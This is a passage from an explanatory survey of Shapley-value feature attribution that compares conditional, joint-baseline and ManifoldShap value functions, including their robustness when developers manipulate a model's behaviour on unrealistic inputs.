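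Causal Shapley values need knowledge that the training data can't supply. Users must put the features into a rough causal order and, for groups of features without an order, decide whether they influence each other or share a common cause. In the table, the job gets anywhere from 0.10 to 0.25 depending on these choices. The method also has to estimate conditional distributions, for which Heskes and colleagues assumed that the features were normally distributed. It can still produce unrealistic inputs, because setting one of two features with a common cause breaks the link between them. Heskes and colleagues didn't test whether practitioners prefer these explanations, leaving that to future user studies.

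### The joint baseline

Yeh and colleagues, who wanted explanations that resist manipulation, argue that the conditional average is also vulnerable to it. If few people share an applicant's income, v({income}) depends entirely on the model's outputs for those few people. A developer can alter these outputs with little loss of accuracy. Frye and colleagues' guarantee holds only for models that agree on every possible case, not for models that differ on rare ones.

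To test this, Yeh and colleagues altered their biased income model, instead of its surrogate, to reverse the model's dependence on sex for unrealistic inputs. More than 99% of its test predictions stayed the same. The marginal attribution to sex became negative, and the conditional attribution, estimated by sampling, fell by more than half.

Their solution is to fill in the missing features from a baseline x′ and multiply the output by the probability density p of the completed input:

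v(S) = f(x*_S, x′_rest) × p(x*_S, x′_rest)

Outputs for rare inputs then get little weight, and the attribution to sex fell only slightly in the same test. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that meets a set of conditions, including this kind of robustness. This function needs only a classifier that distinguishes real from artificial inputs. On their photographs, the classifier took 74 seconds to train, a small fraction of the time a surrogate took.

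The drawback is that the attributions explain f × p instead of f. In the loan data, the baseline applicant has neither a job nor a home, so v(∅) = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and v({job}) = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Adding the job triples the model's output but lowers v, because fewer applicants have a job and no home than have neither.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics give a worse case in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. The model is f = exp(x₁²/2), and the two features are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x₁ and leaves a function of x₂ alone. The version that averages over many baselines therefore gives x₁ no credit for any input, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

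Yeh and colleagues' own image test shows a milder form of the problem. They deleted pixels in order of their attributions and measured how quickly the output fell, using the area under the curve, where lower is better:

| Method | f × p | f alone |
|---|---|---|
| Joint baseline | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Fixed baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional average (surrogate) | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The joint baseline was best at finding pixels that affect f × p, but an ordinary fixed baseline was better at finding pixels that affect the model's output alone.

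### Restricting the average to realistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues' own proposal, ManifoldShap, keeps f as it is and discards the unrealistic inputs. It sets the known features, as in the causal argument, and averages only over completed inputs that fall inside a region Z where real data lie:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x*_S), X in Z]

If it is acceptable to set the model's inputs without accounting for causal links between the real features, one can take the marginal average over only the spliced inputs that a classifier accepts as realistic. This takes little more computation than the full marginal average. If two models differ by at most δ on the set Z of accepted inputs, their estimates v(S) from the features in S also differ by at most δ, however the models behave outside Z.

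Taufiq and colleagues compared the methods on a model that returns the first of two features, which have a correlation of 0.85. For 500 inputs, they checked how often each method ranked the unused second feature above the first. They then changed the model's behaviour only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data and repeated the comparison.

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
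| Setting features without restriction | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

For the original model, the unused feature ranked first for more than 30% of inputs with the conditional average and about 20% with the joint baseline, averaged over many baselines. The conditional result follows from the formula for linear models, which gives the unused feature an attribution of 0.425x₂ and the first feature x₁ − 0.425x₂. The unused feature therefore has the larger attribution whenever x₁ has the same sign as x₂ and less than 0.85 times its magnitude.

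Taufiq and colleagues also built models for the COMPAS data and for US crime statistics that used only race on realistic inputs and two invented columns, correlated with race, on unrealistic ones. Both the unrestricted method and the conditional average ranked an invented column first more often than race. The unrestricted method did so because of how the models behaved on unrealistic inputs, and the conditional average did so because the invented columns were correlated with race. ManifoldShap usually ranked race first and never an invented column. But the same estimated region was used to build the altered models and to restrict ManifoldShap's average. An auditor wouldn't know where a dishonest developer had drawn the boundary, so the protection may be weaker in practice.

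The restriction causes the 4% in the first test, and this figure rises as the features become more alike. In Janzing and colleagues' example with identical features, the only realistic inputs are the two in which the features agree. If the second feature is set to 1, the first must also be 1, so ManifoldShap gives the unused feature 0.25, as the conditional average does. A larger region brings the attributions closer to the unrestricted ones but gives less protection against manipulation. The region also affects v(∅). Excluding the two rare combinations from the loan data, for example, would raise v(∅) from 0.48 to 0.50 and give the job and the home 0.20 each.

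### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about which average is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional average standard, while Günther and colleagues (October 2026) use the marginal average as the common version of SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of feature attribution methods, says the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation and the source of much of the disagreement about the results.

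The choice depends on ease of computation as well as principle. Jullum and colleagues favour the conditional average, but they say the marginal one remains popular because it is much simpler to compute and has easy-to-use software.

Günther and colleagues use the marginal average for a doctor who is deciding whether to trust a model's prediction. They warn that people often mistake the attributions for evidence about real-world causes or statistical relationships. They also show that a single set of attributions may reveal almost nothing about how a complex model behaves. In one of their examples, similar patients of nearly the same age had age attributions with opposite signs.

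Their remedy is to publish each explanation with an "explanation card". For a heart-disease prediction, the card shows the age attributions of the 50 most similar patients, together with the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk when only age varies. If that range is wide, the card tells the doctor not to use the attributions to judge how the risk changes with age.
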